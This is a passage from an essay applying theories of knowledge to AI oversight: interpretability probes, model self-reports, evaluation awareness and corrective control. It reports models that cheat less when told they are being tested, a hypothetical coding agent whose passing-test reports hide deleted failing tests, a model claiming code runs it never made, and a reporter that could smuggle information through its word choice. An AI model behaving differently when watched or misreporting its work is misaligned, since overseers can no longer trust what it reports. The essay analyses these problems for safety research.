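All these replies assume that a model works the same way whether or not anyone is checking it. In a tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without that statement and 53% with it. These results are about actions, and a probe's readings might not change in the same way, but they are a reason to doubt that checked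 cases are a fair sample. OpenAI similarly acknowledges, in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### Adding an ability condition

Pritchard also requires that a belief come from the person's own abilities, which excludes some safe beliefs. In one of his examples, a man called Temp reads a room's temperature from a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. Whenever Temp looks at it, a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room matches the reading. Temp couldn't easily be wrong, but he doesn't know the temperature, because the room's temperature depends on the reading when it should be the other way round.

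An AI system that acts on the world could produce a similar case. Suppose a coding agent always reports that a program passes all its tests, and a script then deletes any test that fails. The report is true by the time anyone reads it and could not easily have been false, but it is not evidence that the agent can tell a working program from a broken one.

The ability condition is added to safety, so it can't turn an unsafe reading into knowledge, and the argument about uncheckable cases is not weakened. The overseer who picked the right one of ten probes by chance may have a safe belief about the bridge if we describe the method narrowly, as using that particular probe. The ability condition still rules out knowledge, because the overseer showed no skill in choosing the probe. An overseer who had separated truth from its most likely rivals and checked how the model uses the direction would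 be in a better position, and could rely partly on other people's work, since Pritchard requires only that success be due to ability to a significant degree.

Applying the condition to the model's own knowledge also raises the question of whether a language model has cognitive abilities in the relevant sense, which is likely to be as controversial as whether it has beliefs.

### Trusting a model's own reports

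If a model were reliably honest, an overseer could ask it questions instead of using a probe. Its answers about the outside world wouldn't have to depend on what it believes, just as Stella's pupils learn about evolution from a teacher who doesn't believe what she teaches. But its answers about what it believes or intends would have to depend on those internal states. Such a report should change if the internal state changes, but not if only the pressure on the model changes.

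Accurate self-reports aren't enough to show that a language model has self-knowledge. Williams and colleagues recount that early studies measured only whether models' reports about themselves were correct. Philosophers pointed out that a model could infer the right answer from training text about similar systems. Later researchers therefore tested whether a model could predict its own behavior better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. If it can, it probably has access to information that the second model lacks.

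Williams and colleagues also distinguish between noticing that someone has altered one's internal state and being able to report what the altered state represents. They cite an analysis by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, which found that a prominent experiment had shown only the first ability. An overseer who wants to know what a model believes needs the model to have the second ability.

The results of Hopkins and colleagues show how a model might report accurately without any such access. Qwen3-235B, a large model, identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. But models generally did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. A third party can often detect a lie from the transcript alone, so a correct confession needn't depend on anything else.

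In one of their settings, a star marked the right answer in every example in the prompt. The model was then asked how scientists should record data about fish populations. It chose "a graph", which was starred but wrong. Its explanation was that a graph was the best tool for comparing quantities, with no mention of the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the processing that writes the explanation may have no information about why the model chose the answer. If so, the model isn't hiding anything, and training it to confess can't give it the missing information.

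### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers both honesty in answers and evidence from activations. To measure honesty, Anthropic used 904 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure. Mythos 5.1 contradicted itself more often than other recent Claude models. When asked to write a conspiracy theory, for instance that the moon landing was faked, the model recognized in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but wrote the piece anyway because it judged the request to be low-harm. This mismatch could be found by reading the model's reasoning, without a probe.

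Anthropic examined activations with a natural language autoencoder, which describes them in English instead of giving a single score for truth. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, one part of the autoencoder turns activations into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that text. Training rewards the two parts for a close reconstruction, so it does not directly require the text to be true.

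Contestants in the Alignment Research Center's competition had suggested much the same idea, which was to train a reporter whose answers would help another AI guess the predictor's activations. The center objected that the reporter could pass information through its choice of words and syntax, regardless of what the answers meant to a person. Whether this happens in Anthropic's system is an empirical question.

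Anthropic had a Claude-based investigator use these descriptions to look for differences between what the model represented and what it wrote. In one case, the model couldn't run code but wrote about a game strategy, "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The description of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". The model's claim was therefore false, but the description doesn't confirm that the model was aware of this, because the autoencoder might itself have inferred from the conversation that no run had taken place.

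Claude grouped the investigator's findings, and people reviewed the groups and the flagged behavior. This review provides some validation, but Anthropic gives no error rate for the descriptions in its account of the method. Anthropic also applied the method to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model, so the results don't show how often the method would raise false alarms in ordinary use or how much it would miss.

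For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic reported a score for how far the model treated a situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the readouts connected this awareness to something the model did. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the audit transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, but finds little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior. A judge's interpretation of the readouts is also weaker evidence that the model used this awareness than an experiment that edits the activations and measures what changes.

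### Detecting and repairing new errors

While sensitivity and safety concern possible errors, Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, asks what can happen once there is an actual one. On this account, an output is "answerable" to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. The system includes the model and whatever records, sensors, tools and reviewers are connected to it for the task. It has "corrective control" only if it can detect and repair a new mismatch, which has five requirements:

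- Information about the relevant fact reaches the system.
- The system can register a mismatch by some standard.
- The check doesn't merely repeat the error that produced the output.
- The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
- The system can make an improvement in time.

Suppose a separate monitor correctly signals when a thermometer drifts, but the staff ignore every alert. The system has no corrective control, because the alerts don't change what anyone does. The same is true when an overseer logs a probe's warnings but never acts on them.

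A model trained only on text has what Reynolds calls derivative answerability. People corrected their writing against the facts, and the model inherits the results. This answerability depends on what the writers were correcting for, and a model trained on propaganda may inherit corrections that made the text more persuasive. A user's correction normally lasts only as long as the conversation, because a finished model's weights are fixed.

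Corrective control and safety can each exist without the other. A frozen model's reading about Australia's capital may be safe, even though the model couldn't correct it if the capital moved. A newsroom that makes many errors and fixes them within the hour has corrective control, but a reader who trusts its first reports could easily end up with false beliefs. For facts that change after training, a live connection to current records can supply the sensitivity that frozen weights lack.

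A probe can serve as one of a system's checks, but its independence depends on the kind of error. Reynolds proposes to measure independence partly by how often a checker repeats an error when the original output is wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 false answers, of which 20 are lies and 80 are sincere mistakes. A perfect probe for belief would expose all 20 lies but repeat all 80 mistakes, because the model believes those answers. A search of outside records might catch many of the mistakes.

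Experiments have yet to confirm Reynolds's framework. It predicts, for example, that access to records will help a model with recent facts but not with tasks that need a new measurement. Reynolds accepts that the framework should predict such results better than a simpler account based only on what information the model has.

Corrective control also can't cover facts that no independent check can reach, so it doesn't answer the argument about uncheckable cases. It does suggest adding independent checks instead of training further on the same labels. For example, a scale under the vault's pedestal might reveal a theft that fools the camera, which more training on the camera's labels can't do.
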